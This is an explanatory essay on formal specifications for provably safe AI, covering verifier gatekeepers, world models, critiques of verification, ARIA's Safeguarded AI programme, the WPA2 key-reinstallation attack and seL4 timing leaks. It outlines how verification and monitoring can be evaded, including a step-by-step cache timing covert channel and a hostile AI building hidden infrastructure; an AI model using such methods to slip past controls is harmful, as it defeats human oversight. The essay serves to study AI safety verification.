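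Real checks fall well short of the ideal calculation. In *FaithSieve* (2026), two experts reviewed 135 formal statements that a model had already judged. The model had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful statements but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones, so unfaithful statements made up 15% of the full set and 11% of the accepted set. Six of those 13 were vacuous or trivial. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), people found 7 or 8 of every 50 statements accepted by a model judge to be unfaithful. *M2F* (2026) uses model reviewers only to sort statements and leaves the decision to a human expert, because the model reviewers may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements.

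Checks on a specification should be independent of its author's reading of it. Tests help if the person who wrote them has not seen the specification, as with the inputs that Codeforces contestants devised to break one another's programs. Attempted proofs and disproofs help because their outcome doesn't depend on how anyone reads the statement. A person still has to notice when the outcome is odd, but most mathematicians would readily agree that the formal statement of an open problem should be rechecked if it has a trivial solution.

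The regress is also less troubling when the question is about a single case. A programmer may misread a postcondition, but anyone can say whether 0 is an acceptable answer for a ladder whose only rung is 463 steps up. Specification authors who had never considered such a case can decide what they want when asked, so they have no earlier intention to misreport. Their answer covers only that input, though, and for a large system the hard part is finding the inputs worth asking about.

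## Provably safe AI and the safety specification

A program's specification covers what the program returns, but proposals for provably safe AI need a specification of what an AI system may do to the world. A machine can then check a proof that the system meets that specification. Engineers can write one for some narrow tasks, such as keeping a car at a distance from the car ahead, but nobody has a satisfactory one for "cause no harm".

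### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people don't need to trust a powerful AI system if they can require it to prove that its actions are safe. The system can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof is simple.

They want hardware to enforce the requirement. A compliant chip would run only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Drones, DNA synthesizers and other dangerous devices would operate under "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks each action against a specification before the device carries it out. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under this plan, the design program would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the synthesizer would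 not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, which a capable enough adversary may find. This is a good reason to prefer a proven property to one that has only survived testing. But the argument applies only to properties that someone has written down, and a system can satisfy all of those and still do harm that nobody thought to exclude.

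The plan has four steps: discover an algorithm, write the specification, generate the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the last two were the hard ones. They wanted humans to control the specification, with AI helping to make sure it was complete. AI systems have since become much better at writing both code and proofs, which leaves the specification as the larger obstacle.

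Tegmark and Omohundro put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier ones. They think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a computer could meet this specification and still let in a thief, because a stolen password is a valid credential. They also mention that the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock proven to open only for the correct code would have met its specification during those years, even though the code was easy to guess.

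### World model, specification and verifier

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a more general proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
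- The verifier checks the AI system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

Ordinary program verification often does not need a world model, because a postcondition relates a program's output only to its input. Harm, however, depends on what happens after the output. For example, a postcondition can limit the drug dose a program recommends, but determining whether that dose would injure a patient requires a model of the patient.

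Let W be the world model, S the safety specification and π the AI system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. The guarantee is then a bound:

> P_W(π violates S) ≤ ε.

P_W is the probability calculated in the world model, and ε is a number that people fix in advance, such as one in a million per year. A proof that the system never violates S is the case ε = 0. If the world model contains several candidate descriptions of the world, the verifier can require the bound to hold for each of them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' slightly more general formal definition, a specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies if the value falls in a permitted range.

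A machine can check the inequality, but people have to choose S and ε. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide on acceptable risks through collective deliberation. The bound also doesn't reliably hold in the real world unless W is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by the strength of their certificates, from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. Levels 4 and 5 use automated testing that tries to trick the system. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

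They prefer this to testing alone because tests can miss serious failures, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but bridge engineers had an easy specification because everyone agrees on what a collapse is.

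### A car that keeps its distance

A self-driving car can show how the three components work together. Suppose that its specification S requires a gap of at least 2 metres to the car ahead:

> for every time t, gap(t) ≥ 2 m.

The world model W contains a single lane with two cars and makes these assumptions:

- The car ahead never reverses and can't brake harder than 8 m/s².
- The self-driving car brakes at 6 m/s² whenever its computer tells it to.
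- The speed readings are exact.
- A sensor measures the gap every half second, and the chance that a reading is off by more than half a metre is at most 1 in 10 million.

Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the sensor reads a gap of 22 metres. The AI driver wants to speed up:

1. The AI driver proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second.
2. The verifier allows for sensor error by subtracting half a metre from the gap, which leaves 21.5 metres.
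3. It calculates the worst case that W permits. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, starting now, and stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The self-driving car covers 10.25 metres while it accelerates to 21 m/s, then brakes and stops after another 21²/(2 × 6) = 36.75 metres. That makes 47 metres in total.
4. The final gap is 21.5 + 25 − 47 = −0.5 metres, which means a collision. The verifier refuses the action.
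5. The AI driver proposes to hold its speed instead. The car now covers 10 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking, so the final gap is 21.5 + 25 − 43.3 = 3.2 metres. The verifier issues a certificate, and the car holds its speed.

If the AI driver has no acceptable proposal, the car brakes. The previous certificate already covers this, because it assumed the car would start braking at the end of its half second.

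An hour's drive involves 7,200 readings. If the car starts at a safe distance, it can violate S only when at least one reading is off by more than half a metre. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for each reading:

> P_W(the car violates S within an hour) ≤ 7,200 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.00072.

If people had set ε at 1 in 1,000 per hour, the car would qualify.

The specification is precise but a poor description of safe driving. It allows the car to hit a cyclist, because it covers only the gap to the car ahead. It can also be impossible to satisfy on a road with two lanes, where another driver can pull in one metre ahead and violate S whatever the self-driving car does. The author would have to decide how quickly the car must restore the gap, and whether it may brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

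Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" for such cases, a set of rules ranked by priority. A designer can rank avoiding a cyclist above staying in the lane, but somebody has to choose the ranking, and the harder conflicts are between risks to different people. They also suggest a backup system that would follow a smaller core specification when the car leaves the situations its world model covers.

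### From no specification to everything people want

Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight kinds of safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The illustrations for a self-driving car show what each level could mean in practice:

| Level | Safety specification | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer trains the car on human driving and hopes for the best |
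| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates safety | People watch recordings and rate the driving |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | "Drive considerately", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Keep at least 2 metres from the car ahead |
| 4 | Logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | Never touch a pedestrian, where a network decides what a pedestrian is |
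| 5 | Rules that AI systems write in parts, with people auditing every part | An AI system formalizes the traffic code and experts check each rule |
| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety properties | Experts formally define every kind of injury the car must avoid |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The car's rules follow from a complete account of human values |

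Dalrymple and colleagues describe level 3 specifications as routine in the design of automatic controllers, for example to keep robots from colliding or to keep drones within a safe region. Level 4 goes further by using a trained network in place of a missing definition, but the proof then covers only what the network recognizes. If a car's network mistakes a person in a wheelchair for a shopping trolley, the car can hit that person without violating its specification.

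Level 5 suits current AI systems, which can draft formal rules far faster than people can. But the level depends entirely on the audit, and programmers have proved poor at noticing errors in AI-written postconditions, even those only a few lines long.

Unlike the rewards that developers usually train AI systems to maximize, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely. A car that must keep a distance of at least 2 metres meets its specification once it is that far away, whereas a car rewarded for every extra metre can always increase its reward by moving further away. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition to relieve "optimisation pressure", because a measure that tracks safety in normal situations can stop doing so when a capable system pushes it to an extreme. They warn that a safety specification for a strong planner may therefore need to be highly accurate.

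They suggest several ways to obtain a safety specification besides writing it by hand. A system could learn it from data about what people choose. But for most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would fit many different sets of preferences. Someone who always takes the train may enjoy trains, be afraid of flying or be unable to afford a car. The learned specification is also usually a neural network that nobody can read, so reviewers have no text to audit.

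A specification could also forbid more than necessary, for example by requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This avoids having to define harm, but most useful work involves influencing the outside world in some way.

Engineers can also specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in every image, but a rule against collisions applies to the whole car and doesn't need that definition.

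A more unusual approach is to model the person and the AI system as partners in a game. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the AI system does best by observing, asking and accepting correction. The specification could then require the AI system to provably benefit the person within the game. A proof would need assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals what they want, which brings back the problem with learning from data.

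### Trying to specify "cause no harm"

In the same form as the car's guarantee, the requirement would be:

> P_W(the action harms at least one person) ≤ ε.

"Harms" needs a definition. A natural one compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise:

> The action harms a person if it causes that person's well-being to be lower than it would have been if the AI system had done nothing.

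This has the right shape, but most of its terms have no formal definition:

| Term | What someone has to decide | Case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Whether people who don't exist yet count | A design for storing nuclear waste |
| Well-being | How to weigh pain, money, freedom and length of life | An operation that prolongs life but leaves the patient disabled |
| What happens | How far ahead to look | A loan that helps this year and bankrupts the borrower in five |
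| Doing nothing | What counts as inaction | A diagnostic system that does not mention a tumour |
| Causes | Who is responsible when several people contribute | A user who misapplies correct advice |

Even if people agreed on all of these, the definition would forbid too much. Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose the best of 200 applicants, and would have hired someone else without it. That person is worse off, so the action counts as harm. Almost any action that affects many people leaves somebody slightly worse off, so the verifier would have to reject nearly all such actions. The specification's author could exclude fair losses, but would then have to define "fair".

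Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases, and they cite attempts to define harm and causation formally, including work by their co-author Joe Halpern. Such work can help structure a definition, but the choices in the table are largely about values. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice also needs a very detailed world model, since the same advice can help one person and injure another. The specification could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's beliefs.

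They also suggest that a specification could refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. This shortens the specification but moves the difficulty into the world model, which has to predict what those people would decide, and someone still has to choose them.

The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues list vary in how hard they are to specify. For AI that translates code between programming languages, the specification is that both versions behave the same and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. An expert could, with some work, make this precise enough for a verifier. For household robots, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the problem of defining safety.

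### Whether narrow specifications are enough

Critics argue that the dangers people most want to exclude are hard to specify formally. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives DNA synthesis and misinformation as examples. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless requires defining harm, but a sequence can do harm in many ways, for instance as the genome of a new virus or when inserted into a human cell. Proving that a chatbot's answers can't misinform requires defining misinformation, which is hard because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

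Dalrymple and colleagues' paper proposes both a narrow and a broad guarantee for DNA synthesizers. The narrow one is that the machine provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and a commenter on the essay cited it to argue that the proposals are more modest than Dickson's objection assumes. The broad one, which appears in a later example, would have the machine reject any sequence that someone could use to make substances harmful to human health. Dickson's objection is strong against the broad version. The narrow one looks feasible, because a developer can list known pathogens, define how closely a sequence must resemble one to count as a match, and prove that the machine refuses every match. But a new virus that resembles nothing on the list would get through, and people worry about AI in biology partly because it could help design one.

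The same problem arises in software, where there is no biology to model. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* agreed that developers can prove that a program never overflows its memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a program can send ordinary requests to a database on the internet and trigger an unknown bug. A specification that excluded this would have to cover every system the program might affect.

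Omohundro's main answer in that discussion was that engineers should design systems so that people can verify them. He wants to secure the infrastructure that an AI system might attack. The database would then have its own specification and proof, and nobody would need to list all the ways other programs could damage it. This is the most convincing reply to the critics, because "nobody without the key can read this file" is much easier to define than "harms nothing". But the approach works only for things that engineers can rebuild, and they can't redesign people to resist manipulation. Another commenter suggested that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro accepted that this was potentially a huge problem.

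Proponents can also accept a specification that is too strict. A hospital could limit an AI system to doses that are safe for every patient, even though some patients need more. Each such limit makes the system less useful than an unrestricted one. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software but calls that approach an uncompetitive alternative to generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once people have good specifications to reuse, but users would still lose whatever a specification forbids.

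Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help write and test specifications by proposing them, criticizing them, and finding cases where two candidates give different results. Dickson doubted in 2024 that AI would help as much with modelling and specification as with proofs. AI systems have since become much better at formalizing textbook mathematics, so his doubt now looks too pessimistic where an agreed text exists, but no agreed text defines harm. An AI system can help by showing a hospital that two definitions of harm give different results for a particular patient, though the hospital still has to decide which result it wants.

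In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. One result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. That alone is not a strong objection, because checking chip designs also involves NP-complete problems, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that engineers were routinely using automatic solvers for this by 2000. Harm would also still need to be defined, even with a faster verifier.

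Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. This is fair, but those approaches rarely promise a guarantee, and calling a system "guaranteed safe" invites people to rely on it in situations its specification doesn't cover.

### What became of ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple designed the programme and published the original plan in early 2024. It would build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that produces solutions together with proofs of their safety, and test it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams were working on methods for such safety-critical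 uses.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning, but it cancelled this part of the programme later that year, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the money to tools that any AI system could use to write and check proofs.

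In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, but let first-round projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the speed of AI progress as the reason and names cybersecurity as the new focus. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason. The original hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. Neither reason concerns the difficulty of writing specifications, so the change is not evidence that the critics were right about harm, though it did move the programme towards tasks that are easier to specify.

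Under the revised plan, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) describes the goal as mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call, closing on 31 October 2026, that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building security-critical software components. The programme ends in late 2027.

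The clearest practical result Ammann cites comes from HACMS, an earlier American programme. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence that a proof can protect a well-specified component against intruders. It does not test the gatekeeper idea, because the specification covered the software's security, not everything the helicopter might do.

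In one of ARIA's own projects, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. The team is now testing applications with industrial partners, but ARIA's description gives no performance figures. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists 22 theoretical projects meant to produce common languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. By September 2026, ARIA had marked at least seven of them as closed.

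A common language would make specifications easier to write and compare, but it would not determine what they should require. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and their assumptions as machines take over the proofs, and the programme funds work on helping people examine them. Some of this work is meant to reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and some is meant to find fair ways to combine the views of people who disagree about which risks are acceptable. The car example leaves out this disagreement because it simply sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 per hour.

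## The world model that a safety proof assumes

The car that kept its distance received a certificate for holding its speed at 20 m/s. The certificate assumed that the car could brake at 6 m/s². Suppose that worn brakes manage only 5 m/s². The car now needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop instead of 33.3, so if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the final gap is

> 21.5 + 25 − 10 − 40 = −3.5 metres,

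and the cars collide. The proof contains no mistake, and the specification still requires a gap of 2 metres. The error is in the world model.

McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) explains why a specification needs a world model. Its example is a program that controls landings at an airport. The program should clear a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway, and whether it does so is a mathematical question about its inputs and outputs. Safe landings also depend on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots and the absence of planes that don't use the system. Proving that landings are safe requires a mathematical theory of pilots and planes, so somebody has to write that theory and judge whether it is true.

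### Smith's argument from the moonrise

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the risen moon, which the designers had not foreseen.

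Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would not have prevented the false alarm. Engineers first form a model of the problem, then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the program and the specification, and the proof still succeeds. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Simulations have the same limit, because a simulator is also built on a model.

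Smith thought every model has to leave things out to be useful. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal and miss bicycles, which contain too little iron. He thought proofs were worthwhile as extra insurance but could not replace experience in real use, which nobody could get for a system meant to fight a nuclear war.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that leaving things out need not make a description false. It can be true that a bowl contains five oranges, whatever else is true of the bowl. A model of how a patient absorbs a drug is riskier because it simulates the patient and may do so badly. Ladkin recommends making doubtful assumptions conditions of the theorem, such as "if the operator follows the procedure, the system stays safe." A proof of that statement can be as rigorous as any other, though he concedes that it may be harder to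 ensure that the operator always follows the procedure. Stating assumptions this way lets readers examine them, but it doesn't help with things nobody thought of, such as the moon at Thule.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more general argument in *Program Verification*. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. A method that completely guarantees a program's performance is therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer was mainly criticizing the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

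Ten researchers protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that the field had ever promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied below the letter that he did not consider verification useless and objected only to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance. The two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter, later took essentially the same position as Smith, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted by the blogger egdaylight).

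Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a vacuous specification. If a specification is always true, one can prove in a single step that a real program on real hardware meets it.

The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989. All applied mathematics has a gap between a model and the thing it describes, yet people still predict the orbits of planets. Models of computers are better than most, because people designed the machines. Barwise thought the environment and the users were far harder to model, since a good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program. Guaranteed safe AI needs a model of both the environment and the users.

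### A Wi-Fi handshake whose proof held

WPA2 is a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. Before a device such as a phone can send data, it and the access point agree on a key in four steps:

1. The access point sends the device a random number.
2. The device chooses its own random number, computes a key from both numbers and a shared secret such as the Wi-Fi password, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same key and tells the device to install it.
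4. The device installs the key, sets a packet counter to 0 and confirms.

Researchers published a security proof for this handshake in 2005. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack on it. If the confirmation in step 4 gets lost, the access point repeats step 3. An attacker can block the confirmation, which makes the device reinstall the same key and reset its counter to 0.

The device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits K that depends only on the key and the counter. When the counter repeats, so does K. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets

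> (packet 1 ⊕ K) ⊕ (packet 2 ⊕ K) = packet 1 ⊕ packet 2,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. K has cancelled out, so anyone who knows packet 1 can read packet 2.

The attack did not contradict the theorem, which established that the key stays secret and that an attacker can't impersonate either side in the handshake. But the theorem's model did not describe when a device installs a key. The encryption method had a separate security proof, which assumed that the counter never repeats under the same key, and nobody had proved that the handshake guaranteed this.

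Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found new attacks that bypassed both fixes. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. The model includes repeated messages, a power-saving mode and an attacker who can exploit repeated counters. The paper uses it to prove that some of the later fixes are sufficient.

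This is good evidence that people can repair a model after a failure, but weaker evidence that they can find the omission in advance, because Cremers and colleagues knew which attacks their model had to reproduce. WPA2 also has a written standard of more than 3,000 pages, whereas most of the world that an AI system acts on has no such description.

### Secrets that leak through timing

The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that programs can't leak secrets to each other without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong, including faulty hardware and errors in about 340 lines of assembly code. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant way for information to flow, but the list says "we know this not to be the case."

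The main omission is timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the approach behind seL4's verification "has no concept of time". Timing can carry a secret because processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. A malicious program that knows a secret bit can pass it to a spy program as follows:

1. The spy fills the cache with its own data.
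2. If the bit is 1, the malicious program reads enough of its own memory to push the spy's data out of the cache. If the bit is 0, it does nothing.
3. The spy reads its data again and measures how long this takes. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

Neither program touches the other's memory, so the attack doesn't contradict the proof. Spectre and many other attacks exploit timing differences like this.

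One remedy is to change the hardware so that it fits a model people can reason about. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a contract for processors. For every component that affects timing, the operating system must be able either to divide it between programs or to clear it and wait until a fixed time before another program runs. Earlier tests of x86 and Arm processors found some of the necessary features missing. A newer RISC-V platform, developed with ETH Zürich, has them. The proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on suitable hardware is still in progress.

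Even after that proof is finished, someone will have to determine whether a particular chip satisfies the contract. Gerwin Klein (2021), who works on seL4, described searching for new hardware vulnerabilities as one way to check the model. Security researchers can judge the results, although a search that finds no vulnerabilities doesn't prove that there are none.

seL4 argues that a complete list of assumptions greatly reduces the work needed to trust a system, because people can examine a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. This is a real reduction in human judgment. It depends on the list being complete, and nobody had listed the missing assumption about Wi-Fi keys.

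### Sets of models and cautious assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong and suggest several ways to allow for this, such as requiring the bound to hold for every model in a set. For the car, the set might include every braking rate from 5 to 7 m/s². If b is the braking rate, the car can hold its speed at 20 m/s and still keep 2 metres only if the sensor reads at least

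> 2 + 0.5 + 10 + 200/b − 25 = 200/b − 12.5 metres.

This is 20.8 metres for b = 6 and 27.5 metres for b = 5. A verifier that had to allow for both values would not have let the car hold its speed at a reading of 22 metres. The extra safety requires almost 7 more metres of road.

A conservative bound works the same way, by allowing for more than the world is likely to do. Dalrymple and colleagues would also use such bounds for people's behaviour. The car's model does this for the driver ahead, assuming limits on what the driver might do without predicting what the driver will do. This is much less useful for a chatbot, because readers can do almost anything with an answer, and a verifier that allowed for all of it would reject nearly every answer.

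Showing that a set or a bound is adequate requires evidence that the real world stays inside it. Brake engineers can test worn brakes on loaded cars, and a regulator can judge whether the tests cover the cars on the road. No profession knows where the limits are for a financial market or a whole population.

### Probabilistic and learned models

A probabilistic model also assigns a probability to each possibility, so the verifier can give a rare brake failure less weight than a common one. Such a model is supported by evidence when events happen about as often as it predicts. This is easy to check for events with a probability of 1%, but not for very rare ones.

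Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that after a million miles without a tester having to intervene, a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of such a clean record would still be

> (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

It takes about 3 million miles to bring this down to 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result could become invalid if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

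When the environment is too complex for engineers to model by hand, an AI system has to learn or write the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Whether training conditions resemble real use |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Whether its predictions hold outside the tests |
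| 2 | A learned collection of causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists trust |
| 3 | Causal models that experts fully audit | Every cause and effect in the model |
| 4 | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics | Whether those laws apply in the situation |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Whether the specification expresses what they want |

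Level 5 avoids the world model problem, but few useful requirements hold in every possible world. Level 4 would take immense computation for anything complicated.

Learned models also tend to be confidently wrong in new situations, which powerful AI is likely to create. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current learned models predict well but usually leave their assumptions, the limits of their uncertainty and what causes what unstated. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how the risk would change if visibility got worse during a drive. Zou presents no experiments, so the paper gives a reason to ask developers for different evidence but doesn't measure how badly their models perform.

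Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that dangerous AI systems would themselves need to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a system trying to do harm needs only one plan that works, and it can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every way the system might do harm. Their better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

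### How doubt about the model weakens the guarantee

Suppose a verifier certifies that the probability of a violation is at most 1 in a million, and experts think there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If the model is wrong, the certificate guarantees nothing, so an overall bound has to allow for a certain violation:

> P(violation) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

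The overall bound is about 1%, or 10,000 times the certified figure. A stronger proof that certified 1 in a billion would still leave the bound at about 1%. Reducing the doubt about the model from 1% to 0.1% would make the bound ten times smaller.

The actual risk may be much lower than the bound. If a wrong model led to a violation only once in a thousand cases, the total would be about 11 in a million. But both the one-in-a-thousand figure and the original 1% need evidence from outside the model. Experts can base the 1% on how often similar models have failed, though there may be few similar models for a new kind of AI system.

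Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a probability δ of being wrong at each of n steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For the car's 7,200 sensor readings in an hour and δ = 1 in a million,

> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^7,200 ≈ 0.0072.

This is ten times the risk of 0.00072 that the car's certificate allowed for.

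### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions can be checked while the system is running, and Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to make this possible. Each time the car brakes, it can measure how quickly it slows down. If it records 5 m/s² instead of 6, it can switch to a safe mode, such as keeping a larger gap or pulling over.

If such a monitor caught 90% of the important model errors in time, and the safe mode always worked, the 1% in the earlier calculation would fall to 0.1%. Engineers could estimate the 90% by fitting worn brakes or covering a sensor and counting how often the car reacts in time. A regulator could judge those tests, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault the engineers thought to try. For example, a monitor that checked whether the Wi-Fi key was still secret would have raised no alarm during the attack.

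The safe mode also depends on a world model of its own. Pulling over is safe only if the brakes still work and there is somewhere to stop. Smith reports that when people first recognized the moonrise problem at Thule, an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

People prevented a disaster at Thule because they had time to discuss the warning and knew things the radar could not detect. Smith therefore suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down. People can provide the same protection for an AI system only if its actions can be delayed long enough for people to review them.

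## Which high-stakes tasks can be given a specification

The car, the Wi-Fi handshake and the seL4 kernel all had properties that engineers could write down. For other high-stakes work, the amount left for people to judge depends mainly on where the specification comes from:

| Source of the specification | Example | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A short statement over vetted definitions | The Riemann hypothesis | Whether the statement is the one mathematicians meant |
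| An existing program | Moving the software tool Bun to another language | Which behaviours of the old program to keep |
| A partial property | Memory safety | Whether the property is enough, and any code the compiler can't check |
| Human intent alone | Whether a new AI model is honest | What honesty requires, and whether the evidence shows it |

### Definitions for new fields

The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state because experts had already vetted the definitions. Mathlib lacks the definitions for much of numerical analysis and many other fields, so people can't yet state those fields' theorems in a few lines. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue that AI systems should therefore formalize whole theories instead of single statements. They divide a theory into four layers, with plane geometry as their example:

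1. basic notions and axioms, such as points and what it means to be on the same side of a line
2. definitions built from these, such as angles and triangles
3. notation, lemmas and tactics
4. the theorems people want, such as Pythagoras's theorem.

The best method reported at the time translated 71.4% of theorem statements correctly, but only after people had written everything those statements depended on. No reported method attempted to write that material. This has changed with Tau Ceti, the AI-written library behind the classification of finite simple groups, which defines many groups that Mathlib lacks, though experts still have to review those definitions.

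### An existing program as the specification

When programmers move software to another language, the old program can serve as the specification. Exact agreement means that

> for every input x, new(x) = old(x).

When a program is ported from one language to another, nobody has to write down what the program is for. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a port. Bun runs JavaScript programs and belongs to Anthropic, where Sumner works. Up to about 64 Claude agents at a time translated its 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust, and the port was ready to merge after 11 days. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

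Nobody proved that the two versions agree. Sumner relied on Bun's test suite, which makes about 1.4 million checks on Linux. Willison (2026) considers it crucial that the suite was written in TypeScript, a separate language, so the same tests could run on both versions.

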